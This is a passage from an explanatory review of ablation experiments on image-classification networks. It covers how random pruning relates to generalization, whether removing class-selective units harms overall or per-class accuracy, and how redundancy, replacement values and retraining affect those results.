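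They trained 324 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, all with batch normalization, and ranked them by how well they withstood pruning. They also ranked the networks by generalization gap and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They then calculated tau while changing one training setting at a time. The margin measure in the table is based on how far training images are from the boundary between classes.

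| What varied between networks | Random pruning | Margins |
|---|---:|---:|
| All settings together | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Dropout rate only | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Depth only | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Width only | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Data augmentation only | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Weight decay only | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Average of the five single settings | 0.21 | 0.33 |

Most of random pruning's apparent success at predicting generalization comes from differences in dropout rate. This is a problem because dropout randomly removes units during training, so it would be expected to make a network robust to pruning whether or not it improved generalization. Margins also depend heavily on dropout, but they still do fairly well when only depth varies. On a test for a direct causal link with generalization, random pruning scored 0.04 and margins scored 0.18. Kuhn and colleagues concluded that such a link was somewhat less likely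 for pruning than for margins.

*AL2* (2020), which proposes an extra training penalty on activations, uses the area under the ablation curve as one check on generalization and reports results that agree with its other checks. But a larger area does not always mean better performance. In one comparison, two networks trained with dropout, one with the penalty and one without, performed similarly, although the area was larger for the one with the penalty.

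Other researchers also disturbed networks and measured the effect on accuracy, but without removing units. Morwani, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2020) used a measure based on resistance to noise in *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks*, and came fifth in a NeurIPS competition on predicting generalization. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021) instead blends the training images with one another, and reports better predictions than the leading earlier measures on most of the competition's tasks. Robustness to random ablation seems to predict generalization, but only moderately well, and other measures have since predicted it better.

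### Random removal and targeted removal

Collins and colleagues found that removing the directions that accounted for most of a layer's activity harmed networks trained on true labels more than those trained on shuffled labels. By contrast, the phrase "less reliant on single units" suggests that a network that generalizes well would also be less affected by losing its most important parts. They noted that their finding conflicts with the interpretation of the 2018 ablation results. The directions they removed were weighted sums of units, so the finding doesn't directly concern single units.

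Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity*, removed units from a deep layer and measured the effect on each class separately. They ranked the units by their total activity on the training images of a class, then removed them from the most active down until accuracy on the class fell to chance. Then they restored the units and removed them from the least active up, noting the point at which accuracy was highest. If a layer has 500 units, and accuracy falls to chance after 100 removals in the first test and peaks after 400 in the second, then losing 100 units is enough to destroy recognition of the class, and the 100 units left in the second test are enough for the best accuracy. Their main score adds these two groups of 100 and divides by twice the size of the layer, which gives 0.2. A low score means that the class depends on a small group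 of units.

Networks that generalized better had lower scores. Zhao and Zhang trained 80 networks with 16 layers each on CIFAR-100 and predicted the generalization gap from this score and the area between the two curves. The predicted and true gaps had a correlation of 0.979 in the 72 networks used to fit the prediction, and the typical error in the other eight was about 5 percentage points. Shuffled labels produced part of the variation in the gap, which probably made the gap easier to predict. Five ImageNet networks trained without shuffled labels showed the same pattern, but five is a very small sample.

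These results are compatible with the random ablations. In the invented example of 100 units, removing the ten most important ones disables the network that uses only ten, but removes only an eighth of the memorizing network's useful units. A network can tolerate random losses well because most of its units matter little to any given class. The 2018 experiments support the claim that networks that generalize well tolerate the loss of random units, but not the broader claim that such networks don't depend heavily on any small group of units.

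### Why this doesn't make selective units useless

Random ablation curves do not measure selectivity, so low reliance on single units does not by itself show that selectivity is harmful. Suppose a network has ten classes and 100 hidden units, with ten units for each class that respond only to that class, and any one of the ten is enough to recognize it. If an experimenter removes half the units at random, the chance that any class loses all ten is below 1%. The network is therefore very robust to random ablation, even though every unit has a selectivity index of 1.

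Overall accuracy can also hide losses confined to a few classes, such as those Zhou and colleagues found when they removed single units. Zhao and Zhang ranked units by how active they were for a class, which is different from selectivity because a unit may be highly active for every class. The batch normalization experiment comes closest to connecting selectivity with reliance on single units, but it compares two kinds of network that differ in many other ways. To find out whether selective units matter more than other units, experimenters have to compare units within the same trained network.

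## Does removing the most selective units hurt overall accuracy most?

In the second half of their 2018 paper, Morcos and colleagues tested whether removing more selective units reduced accuracy more. They calculated each unit's class selectivity index, then removed the units one at a time. They used the same three kinds of network as in the first half (for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), but trained them only on true labels.

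They measured damage by the rise in test loss, not the fall in accuracy. Loss, the quantity that training minimizes, is more sensitive than accuracy because it grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. If removing a unit lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.7 for a picture of a dog, the loss rises even though the answer is still right.

The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095 in the MNIST network, where many highly selective units made hardly any difference when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing less selective units tended to do more damage. In the ImageNet network, a ResNet-50, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Mutual information also predicted damage poorly.

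Most of the negative relation between selectivity and damage in the CIFAR-10 network came from its early layers. In the later layers, where units are more likely to resemble object detectors, the two were unrelated. These results do not show that selective units are harmful. Even a strong negative correlation could occur if every unit were useful and the selective ones were just less useful. To show that a unit is harmful, an experimenter has to remove it and find that the network improves.

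Morcos and colleagues also compared selectivity with the L1 norm of each unit's filter (the sum of the absolute values of its weights). Researchers studying pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller, had found that this norm predicts how much damage removing a filter does. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that if selectivity also predicted damage, the two should be correlated. They found no correlation in the ImageNet network and a negative one in the CIFAR-10 network. This is weaker evidence than the ablations, because two things can predict the same outcome without being correlated with each other. For example, ability and hours of study can both predict exam marks even if able students study no more than others.

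### Why layers need separate comparisons

In both convolutional networks, selectivity increased with depth. In all three networks, removing a unit from an early layer did more damage than removing one from a late layer. Pooling units from different layers can therefore produce a negative correlation even if selective units matter more within every layer. Four invented units show how:

| Unit | Layer | Selectivity index | Damage from removal |
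|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | Early | 0.1 | 5 |
| B | Early | 0.2 | 6 |
| C | Late | 0.6 | 1 |
| D | Late | 0.7 | 2 |

Within each layer, removing the more selective unit hurts overall accuracy more. But across all four units, the rank correlation between selectivity and accuracy loss is −0.6. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) argue in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* that something similar happened in the 2018 ablation experiments. They trained 35 to 50 fully connected networks for each setting, using MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing in ten classes) and CIFAR-10. They then ranked the units by several measures and removed them cumulatively, starting from either the lowest or the highest score.

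One measure was mutual information. Another, which they call Kullback-Leibler selectivity, compares how often a unit is on for a given class with how often it is on overall, and takes the class for which the difference is largest. If *t* is the unit's state (on or off) and *y* the class, the formula is

$$\max_{y}\sum_{t}P(t\mid y)\log_2\frac{P(t\mid y)}{P(t)}$$

A unit that is on for one of ten equally common classes and off for the rest scores log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A unit that is off for one class and on for the rest gets the same score, although its ordinary selectivity index is only about 0.06. The measure therefore counts some units as selective that the ordinary index would not.

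When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units of an MNIST network together, removing those with the least mutual information did more damage than removing units at random. The difference was small in networks trained with a penalty on large weights and large in networks trained with dropout. They attribute the extra damage to the least informative units being mostly in the first layer, so that removing them also removed the general features that the second layer used to build more class-specific ones.

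Ranking units within each layer gave a different result. In networks with ReLUs and without batch normalization, removing a layer's highest-scoring units generally did more damage than random removal, and removing its lowest-scoring units did less. This held for both mutual information and Kullback-Leibler selectivity, though not in every layer. In the second layer of a FashionMNIST network, for example, removing the units with the lowest Kullback-Leibler selectivity did more damage than random removal.

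Inactive units explain some of this positive relation. In the CIFAR-10 network's third hidden layer, only about 70 of the 250 units were active. The network could not classify without those 70, but removing all the others barely affected it. A unit that never responds scores zero on both measures and does no damage when removed, so a layer with many inactive units will show a positive relation even if selectivity makes no difference among the active ones.

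The reanalysis is most relevant to the MNIST correlation of 0.095, which pools two layers of a fully connected network and could hide a positive relation within each. It applies less well to the convolutional networks, because Morcos and colleagues had already separated their layers, and the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network still showed a negative relation. They had also used batch normalization, and Amjad and colleagues found no clear relation in their own networks with batch normalization or with sigmoid units, which map their input to a value between 0 and 1 instead of setting negative values to zero.

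The relation is plausibly negative in early layers because the useful units there respond to edges and colours that occur in every class. Amjad and colleagues cite an experiment by Ukita in which removing orientation-selective filters from shallow layers did more harm than removing unselective ones. A unit can therefore be very important and highly selective for a feature but still have a low class selectivity index.

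### Deleting units near the output

Kanda and colleagues, in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, focused on the layers where selectivity is highest. They deleted the 4,096 units of the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7 one at a time in AlexNet and VGG-19, both pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the rank correlations between selectivity and the change in loss, and the median change in loss after deleting one unit.

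| Layer | Selectivity index and change in loss | Sparseness and change in loss | Median change in loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet fc6 | −0.43 | −0.51 | +0.053% |
| AlexNet fc7 | −0.09 | −0.08 | +0.064% |
| VGG-19 fc6 | −0.32 | −0.41 | +0.023% |
| VGG-19 fc7 | −0.10 | −0.13 | +0.030% |

The correlations are negative throughout, but close to zero in fc7, the last hidden layer. Kanda and colleagues found a similar negative relation in all but one of AlexNet's convolutional layers and all but two of VGG-19's. The 2018 result showed no relation in later layers, and Kanda and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or training may explain the discrepancy.

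The paper's full title ends with "improves classification performance", which is true of only some selective units. In AlexNet's fc6, deletion lowered the loss for 597 of the 2,048 units with above-median selectivity, or about 29%. The figure for VGG-19 is about 30%. The effects were also tiny. Deleting the paper's example of a selective unit lowered the loss by 0.051%, whereas deleting its example of a non-selective unit raised it by 0.293%. When deleting a unit helped overall, it generally hurt recognition of the class that the unit responded to most.

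"Non-selective" is a relative term here. The non-selective example had an index of 0.71, which means that it responded about six times as strongly to its top class as to the others on average. The median index in AlexNet's fc6 was 0.90, a ratio of 19 to one. These values are probably inflated because Kanda and colleagues used only five images per class. The top class is the one with the largest of 1,000 averages, and with so few images in each average, chance alone can make one stand out.

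The experiment also used the five images in each class that the networks recognized best, so it provides little evidence about hard images, where a single unit's output might decide the answer.

Their last experiment suggests that selective units are useful. They split a layer's units at the median selectivity index and deleted many at once, varying the proportions of selective and non-selective units in sets of 1,000. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring answers. Accuracy was higher when the layer contained both kinds of unit than when it contained only one. Deleting one selective unit from a layer with about 2,000 others evidently has a different effect from deleting all of them.

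### Units that can stand in for each other

One reason for this difference is that several units may carry the same information. Suppose two units give the same output for every image. For a picture of a dog, each adds 4 to the "dog" score, and the highest score of any other class is 3. With both units, the dog score is 8. Removing either one lowers it to 4, which is still enough for the right answer, but removing both lowers it to 0, and the network gets the image wrong. If the network's overall accuracy is 90% with at least one of the units and 80% with neither, single-unit ablation shows no loss for either unit, even though removing both lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points.

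Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, proposed that selective units matter little because other units can replace them. They measured replaceability as follows:

1. Generate an image that makes the unit's activation as high as possible compared with the average activation of the other units in its layer.
2. Show this image to the network and record the activation of every unit in the layer.
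3. Calculate the share of units in the layer that respond to the image more strongly than the target unit does.

If 16 of a layer's 64 units respond more strongly than the target unit to the image designed for it, the score is 0.25. A score of zero means no other unit responds as strongly as the target unit.

In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the more selective units in the early layers scored higher on a measure of how well other units could replace them. This relation weakened with depth. In the fully connected layer before the classifier, units were highly selective but most scored zero, so by this measure other units could not replace them. The early layers of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern, but a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet showed no correlation between selectivity and score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with their account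 and that a single metric is not enough.

Because the measure compares raw activations, a unit with large weights may appear able to replace many others simply because it responds strongly to almost any image, even though its response carries different information. The reported results also relate replaceability to selectivity, not to the damage from ablation. The explanation is reasonable for early layers, but there is little evidence for it.

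Removing units in pairs tests redundancy more directly. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes and colleagues did this with an MNIST network that had only 20 units in its first hidden layer. They found that removing some pairs did more damage than the sum of the two separate removals. Without one such pair, the network misclassified more than half of the images of the digit 6 that it had still classified correctly after losing either unit alone.

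Redundancy can also have the opposite effect and make a dispensable unit appear essential. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) shows how this could happen with a simple construction. A unit with activation 2 and a weight of 1 on the "dog" score adds 2 to that score. If two identical copies replace it, one with a weight of 5.5 and the other with a weight of −4.5, they add 11 and −9, which still comes to 2. Removing the second copy raises the contribution to 11, and removing the first instead lowers it to −9. Either ablation badly distorts the score, although a single unit with a weight of 1 could replace both copies.

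Casper and colleagues distinguish redundant units, whose activity can be reproduced from that of other units, from prunable units, which can be removed without changing the network's answers. They found signs that widening a network does not always increase both kinds to the same degree. In AlexNets trained on CIFAR-10, widening the layers greatly increased robustness to random ablation with one method of setting the starting weights, but much less with another. With the second method, the extra width mostly produced highly correlated units.

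A third possibility is that two units are informative only in combination. Amjad and colleagues give an example with two classes and two binary units. An image belongs to the first class if exactly one unit is on, and to the second if both are on or both are off. If the four combinations are equally common, each unit is on for half the images in each class, so its selectivity index and its mutual information with the class are both zero. Together the units identify the class perfectly, and fixing either one at zero reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%. This simple distributed representation shows that units with no selectivity can be among the most important.

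### What the removed unit is replaced with

The constant that replaces a unit's output can affect which units appear important. For example, a unit might output 11 for five of ten classes and 9 for the other five, which gives it a selectivity index of only about 0.05. It feeds through a weight of 1 into a unit in the next layer that has a bias of −10, so the output and the bias add up to +1 or −1. If an experimenter fixes the output at its average of 10, this sum becomes 0, and the next unit can still respond to its other inputs. If the experimenter fixes the output at zero, the sum becomes −10, and the next unit's ReLU outputs zero for nearly every image.

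Zero replacement therefore removes this unit's information and also disables a unit that depends on it. A highly selective unit doesn't have this problem if it already outputs zero for most images. In principle, zero replacement therefore makes unselective units with a steady background response appear more important than their information warrants, which could contribute to a negative correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it.

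Morcos and colleagues found that setting a unit's activation to zero did less damage in their CIFAR-10 network than setting it to its average. Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this as a general rule. In their ReLU networks trained with dropout, zero did less damage, especially in the second layer. In those trained with a penalty on large weights instead, the average sometimes did less. Which value did less damage also depended on the order in which they removed the units. A ranking of units by damage is therefore more convincing if it holds for both values.

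### Letting the network retrain

Training sets the weights of the later layers while a unit is present. Removing the unit leaves those weights poorly suited to their input, so the network may fail even if the remaining units contain all the information it needs. Retraining lets the later layers adjust.

Meyes and colleagues identified the two convolutional layers of VGG-19 where ablation did the most damage, removed 25% of the filters from one of them, and retrained only the deeper layers. After one pass through the training images, top-5 accuracy was within a percentage point of its original value. They then alternated removal and retraining until about 80% of the layer's filters were gone, and accuracy recovered to within 4 points of the original. Ablation can therefore cause a large immediate drop in accuracy even when the network can do without most of the removed filters after retraining.

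In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), a different team from the 2019 one, combined ablation with retraining. They state that their "neurons" are single weights, not whole units. Setting one weight to zero cuts one connection and leaves the rest of the unit in place. They tested whether large weights are important and did not measure class selectivity.

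One study ranked all the weights of a trained network by absolute value and divided them into ten equal groups. The researchers set one group to zero, froze it there, and retrained the remaining weights for 20 passes through the data. They tested LeNet-5 (a small early convolutional network), ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and on Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The networks recovered from the loss of any group except the largest 10% of weights. It is unclear how much accuracy they lost in that case, because the abstract puts accuracy 10 to 20% below its original level, while the results section reports that both ResNets fell to roughly chance on CIFAR-10.

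When the researchers divided the top 10% of weights further, they found that the lasting damage in the ResNets came from a narrow band around the largest 0.1%. After removing other parts of the top 10%, they could retrain the networks to nearly full accuracy. They caution that removing so many large weights may have left the network with too little capacity. The number of weights removed can't explain the damage by itself, because the networks recovered from losing each of the other groups, which were equally large.

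Chen, Yin and colleagues also compared the largest 10% of weights with the 10% whose individual removal reduced accuracy most. The two groups shared at most about a quarter of their weights, compared with the tenth expected by chance. But they acknowledge that in large networks, removing one weight changes accuracy so little that the ranking by lost accuracy is mostly noise. They also give no measure of variation between runs. If size is an unreliable guide to importance, the 2018 paper's comparison of selectivity with the L1 norm is even less informative about selective units, although a filter's total weight may be a better guide than a single weight.

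### Units on which overall accuracy does depend

Some units may still matter more than others, even though selectivity doesn't predict how much damage removing them does. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) looked for important units using the Shapley value instead of selectivity. The Shapley value is a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

To apply it to a network, start with all units disabled and restore them one at a time in a random order. Each unit receives credit for the change in accuracy when it returns. Its Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders:

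$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[V(S_{\pi}^{i}\cup\{i\})-V(S_{\pi}^{i})\right]$$

where π is a random order, *S* is the set of units restored before unit *i*, and *V* is the network's accuracy with a given set of units working.

This handles the duplicate units A and B better than single-unit ablation does. With the other units left in place for simplicity, accuracy is 80% without A and B and 90% with one or both. Restoring either unit first raises accuracy by 10 points, and restoring the other then adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each has a value of 5 points, and the two values add up to the pair's 10-point contribution.

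There are far too many possible orders to try them all. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sampled orders at random, skipped the stages where so many units were missing that the network no longer worked, and spent most of their samples on units whose place in the top 100 was uncertain. They disabled a unit by fixing it at its average output.

They applied the method to Inception-v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet with 17,216 filters. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%, and removing the top 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 filters at random made no difference, which is not very surprising, since a random set of 20 has only about a 2% chance of including any of the top 20. When they ranked filters by neuron conductance, an earlier score based on gradients, they had to remove about twice as many to reduce accuracy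 to chance.

Dropout can reduce this dependence. Ghorbani and Zou also trained SqueezeNet, a smaller network, to classify faces by gender, with and without dropout on its filters. The version with dropout withstood the loss of its 30 highest-value filters better, although its initial accuracy was slightly lower (95% instead of 98%).

These results are only indirect evidence about class selectivity. More of Inception-v3's top 100 filters were in early layers, where selectivity was lowest in the networks that Morcos and colleagues studied. Pictures of what activates the critical filters show that the early ones responded to properties such as white or black areas and vertical stripes, and the later ones to how colourful or crowded an image was. None of these properties is specific to a single class. These findings fit the idea that overall accuracy depends most on units that serve many classes,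 but testing it properly would require comparing Shapley values with selectivity indices layer by layer.

Removing a unit that matters to several classes can also lower overall accuracy more than removing one that matters to a single class. In the small MNIST network of Meyes and colleagues, the most damaging single ablation lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points and nearly destroyed recognition of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing a unit that served mainly the digit 1 lowered it by 11.6 points. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test images, so removing a unit that matters to only one digit can't reduce overall accuracy by much more than 10 points, however essential the unit is to that digit. With the 1,000 equally common classes of ImageNet, the limit is 0.1 points.

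## Do single units matter for the recognition of particular classes?

Finding out whether a class depends on a unit requires measuring accuracy on that class separately. Zhou and colleagues did this in their 2018 reply to Morcos and colleagues. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on ImageNet and on Places. They removed one unit at a time and recorded each class's loss of accuracy on held-out images, which they call the class accuracy drop. Its average over all classes equals the drop in overall accuracy, because every class has the same number of test images. Its largest value, the max class accuracy drop, measures how much the unit matters to the class that its removal affects most.

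### What one unit can cost a class

One unit in the fifth convolutional layer (conv5) of the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Another unit in the same network responds to waterfalls. Removing it lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also reduced accuracy on fountains and hot springs.

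For more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

Removing a single unit can hurt classes that are unrelated in meaning. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a unit that responds to signs on a white background most impaired recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, presumably because all three often carry lettering. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes a unit in ResNet-50 that responds mainly to cats' eyes, and removing it mainly lowers accuracy on cat-like animals. In both cases the unit responds to a visual feature and matters for whichever classes have that feature.

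### Why the average hardly moves

Places has 365 classes, so losing 50 percentage points of accuracy on one class lowers overall accuracy by 50/365, or about 0.14 points. Zhou and colleagues give this as the main reason the overall drop is small.

Leavitt and Morcos describe the result differently, writing that a "compensatory increase in accuracy for other classes" can often leave overall accuracy unaffected. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) repeats this account. Zhou and colleagues found gains but describe them as slight, limited to a few classes and without any meaningful pattern.

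For the bed unit, averaging over 365 classes is enough to explain why overall accuracy barely moved, even if no class gained. The overall drop of 0.2 points adds up to a net loss of 73 points over all classes. Youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of these, which leaves 35 points for the other 363 classes, or about a tenth of a point each. Because the two overall accuracies are rounded, the true net loss could be anywhere from about 37 to 110 points, but even the lowest figure is close to the 38 points lost in those two classes. Gains in some classes may still well have offset further losses in others, since a net figure can't rule this out.

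Gains in accuracy on single classes after removing a unit are easier to see in a network with only ten classes. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes and colleagues removed single units from the first hidden layer of their small MNIST network. The largest gain came from removing unit 3, which raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points but lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points. Averaged over the ten digits, the gain offset only about half a point of the loss.

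Removing some pairs of units raised accuracy by more than the two separate removals added together. Removing units 5 and 10 raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.16 points, compared with 3.14 and 0.45 points for removing each alone. Meyes and colleagues suggest that training leads the network to get a few images of one digit wrong in exchange for getting many more images of other digits right. Removing a unit can undo part of that trade. They also found that removing groups of similar filters from a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet raised accuracy for some classes, mostly when the groups were small and came from layers that mattered little overall.

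In the small network, classes also differ in how much they depend on single units. Meyes and colleagues trained 20 copies from different starting weights and measured how much the loss on each digit varied depending on which unit was removed. On average, it varied much more for the digits 1 and 4 than for 2, so recognition of a 2 seems to be spread more evenly over the layer. The pattern differed between copies, however, and some had a much more localized representation of certain digits than others did.

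### How much of the worst loss is luck?

The max class accuracy drop is the largest of hundreds of per-class drops, each measured on a limited set of images, so some class will appear to lose a lot of accuracy by chance even if the unit has no special connection to any class.

Chance alone can make a unit look important for a particular class. Suppose that removing a unit changes the outcome for a random 4% of images, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, so that no class has any real loss. With 200 test images per class, about eight outcomes change in each class, and in some classes most of them will happen to change for the worse. By a rough calculation, the worst-affected of the 365 classes in Places would typically lose about 4 percentage points of accuracy. In ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50 test images per class, the loss would typically be about 10 points.

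A max class accuracy drop of 10 points therefore means little by itself in an ImageNet network. The drops of 23 points for youth hostel (46 of its 200 images) and 50 points for waterfall (100 of 200) are much too large for chance to explain. The claim that more than half of the conv5 units have a max class accuracy drop above 10 points is less reliable as an exact count, because chance will have pushed some units above that threshold.

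Zhou and colleagues included a comparison that deals with most of this problem, although they introduced it to test whether the effect is specific to units. They removed random directions instead of units:

1. Treat the activations of a layer's units as coordinates, and rotate the axes at random. This gives the same number of new coordinates, each a weighted sum of all the units.
2. Set one of the new coordinates to zero.
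3. Rotate back, so that the next layer receives its input in the usual form. Without the second step, the network's answers would not change at all.

Suppose a layer has only two units, a bed unit and a waterfall unit, and a picture of a bedroom gives them activations of 10 and 0. After a rotation of 45 degrees, both new coordinates are about 7.1. Setting one to zero and rotating back leaves the bed unit at 5 and moves the waterfall unit to 5 or −5, depending on which coordinate was removed. The network loses half of its evidence for a bed, whereas setting the bed unit itself to zero would remove all of it. In a layer of 256 units, removing a random direction would on average take away only 1/256 of the bed unit's activation if no other unit were active.

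Zhou and colleagues also calculated the max class accuracy drop for each random direction, using the same classes and test images. Chance inflates these maxima, as it does those for units. In both conv5 of AlexNet and the last block of ResNet18, removing units still hurt the worst-hit class clearly more than removing random directions did, so the class-specific damage isn't just a product of taking the maximum. This doesn't settle whether units are special, since they could be compared with many other directions. Removing units also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was so small that the researchers had to magnify the scale a thousand times to make it visible.

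The comparison is imperfect because chance inflates the maximum more when a removal changes more answers. The two maxima are therefore equally inflated only if removing a unit and removing a random direction change about the same number of answers. A more direct check would be to find the worst-hit class with half of the images and measure its loss on the other half. That loss would not be inflated, because the second half plays no part in choosing the class.

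### Does selectivity predict the damage?

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether removing more selective units does more damage to the worst-hit class, and their explanation makes clear that they found it does. They report this as a "negative correlation" between selectivity and the max class accuracy drop, which makes sense if a loss of 20 points is written as −20, so that larger losses are lower numbers. For overall accuracy, they report a positive correlation, which by the same convention means that removing more selective units did less damage, in line with the 2018 result of Morcos and colleagues.

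The more selective units in the Places AlexNet tended to matter less for overall accuracy and more for one particular class. The same was true of units whose activation closely tracks the predicted probability of a class, and of units that closely match a visual concept. Of these two measures, the match with a concept was the weaker predictor of damage to the worst-hit class. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that units matching a concept contribute to many classes. The L1 norm of a unit's weights predicted both the loss of overall accuracy and the damage to the worst-hit class. These correlations apparently pool units from all layers, so they could partly reflect differences between layers rather than between units in the same layer.

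In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested whether the class that loses the most accuracy when a unit is removed could be predicted from the unit's scores. They trained five copies of AlexNet on Places from different random starting weights, fitted a logistic regression to the conv5 units of three copies, and tested it on those of the other two. Given a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes, the regression predicted the correct class for 38.08% of the units. It was right for 38.28% when given the unit's correlations with class probabilities instead, 38.67% when given its matches with visual concepts, and 39.06% when given all three.

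Guessing at random among 365 classes would be right 0.27% of the time. That is too easy a baseline for the model's 38%, because a model could beat it by always naming the class that is most often the worst hit. The task was still hard, since the model had only 768 units to learn from, about two per class, and had to work on networks it had never seen. The target is also noisy. If removing a unit lowers accuracy by 12 points on one class and 11.5 on another, a single image out of 200 decides which class counts as the right answer. The differences between the measures are too small to mean anything, since visual concepts beat selectivity by only three of the 512 conv5 units in the two copies.

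For about six units in ten, though, the model was wrong about the class. Leavitt and Morcos also point out that the class whose recognition suffers isn't always the one the unit prefers. This may be because some classes can be recognized from other clues. A bedroom usually contains a wardrobe or a bedside lamp, for example, while a youth hostel without its bunk beds may look like any other room. The class that activates a unit most can therefore depend on it less than a class that activates it somewhat less strongly.

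### Training can spread the load

How much a class depends on a single unit also varies with the training method. Zhou and colleagues compared their Places AlexNet with a version that had batch normalization in all five convolutional layers. The two networks had similar accuracy, but removing a unit from any convolutional layer of the batch-normalized version generally caused a smaller drop in accuracy for the class most affected. This is consistent with the earlier finding by Morcos and colleagues that batch normalization lowered the selectivity of units in their CIFAR-10 networks.

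In another version, they applied dropout to conv5 at a rate of 0.5. This lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points and, as expected, greatly reduced the damage from removing any one conv5 unit. Less predictably, removing units from conv4, the layer below, did more damage to single classes than it did without dropout, so some of the class-specific information seems to have moved down a layer. Far fewer conv5 units matched a visual concept when dropout was used.

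### Small sets of units

If a class depends on several units, removing them together should lower its accuracy much more than removing one. Zhou and colleagues tested this in conv5 of the Places AlexNet with a greedy procedure. For each class, they removed the unit whose removal lowered accuracy on that class the most, then chose the next from the remaining units in the same way. On average, removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

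Luck also inflates these figures. At each step, the procedure picks the most damaging of about 250 units, apparently using the same images later used to measure the damage. Comparing with random units doesn't correct for this, because those units weren't picked for their effect.

Bau and colleagues avoided the problem in their 2020 study. In the Places-trained VGG-16 that contains the airplane unit, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy for a given class on the training images. They then removed sets of units and measured the loss of accuracy on held-out images. For ski resorts, the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

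Each class was scored on a two-way test, such as whether or not an image shows a ski resort. As with the airplane unit, the score is balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognizing ski resorts and to rejecting other images. Accuracy on all 365 classes is ordinary accuracy.

| Units left in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
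| Without the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The two-way scores make the damage look smaller than it is. If the network hardly ever mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a score of 81.4% means that it recognizes about 63% of ski resorts, a score of 64.0% means about 28%, and a score of 53.5% means about 7%. Removing 20 of the 512 units therefore destroyed nearly all recognition of the class. Across classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its two-way score to 53.0% on average, whereas removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

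The experiment that kept only 20 units is harder to interpret. A network that recognized 90% of ski resorts but also mislabeled 35% of all other scenes as ski resorts would score 77.5%, almost exactly the reported figure. A network can therefore get a high two-way score despite many false alarms, and these may be common in one that can recognize almost no other classes. The 20 units evidently carry much of the information about ski resorts, but the score doesn't show that they are enough to recognize ski resorts in normal use.

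The 20 units most important for ski resorts also matter for other classes. Removing them lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 points, or about 255 points summed over the 365 classes. Complete failure on ski resorts would account for at most 100 of these. More generally, listing the 20 most important units for each of the 365 classes gives 7,300 entries, but there are only 512 units. Each unit must therefore appear on about 14 lists on average.

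This fits another of their findings. Units that mattered to many classes matched visual concepts best, while units that mattered to only one class, or to none, were harder to interpret. A snow unit, for example, is useful for every snowy scene. The units that are easiest to name may therefore be less class-selective than their names suggest, even though removing them seriously impairs recognition of particular classes.

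### Removing the face units

Some of the strongest evidence that a brain region serves a particular category comes from patients who lose the ability to recognize that category after a brain injury. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, did the equivalent experiment on an AlexNet. They trained it on ImageNet pictures without class labels, using a method that teaches the network to tell each image apart from every other. They then identified the units in each layer that responded significantly more to faces, bodies, scenes or written words than to the other categories. To test recognition, they trained a simple classifier on the network's final features, which put the correct class among its top five answers for 61.5% of images.

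Setting all the face-selective units to zero impaired recognition most for several breeds of dog and for classes whose pictures often contain people, such as "seat belt" and "cradle". The ten most affected classes lost 53.2 points on average. Removing the scene-selective units instead raised the same ten classes by 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues used separate images to pick the ten classes and to measure their losses, so luck in the choice can't explain the difference. When they removed the same number of random units, no group of classes was especially affected.

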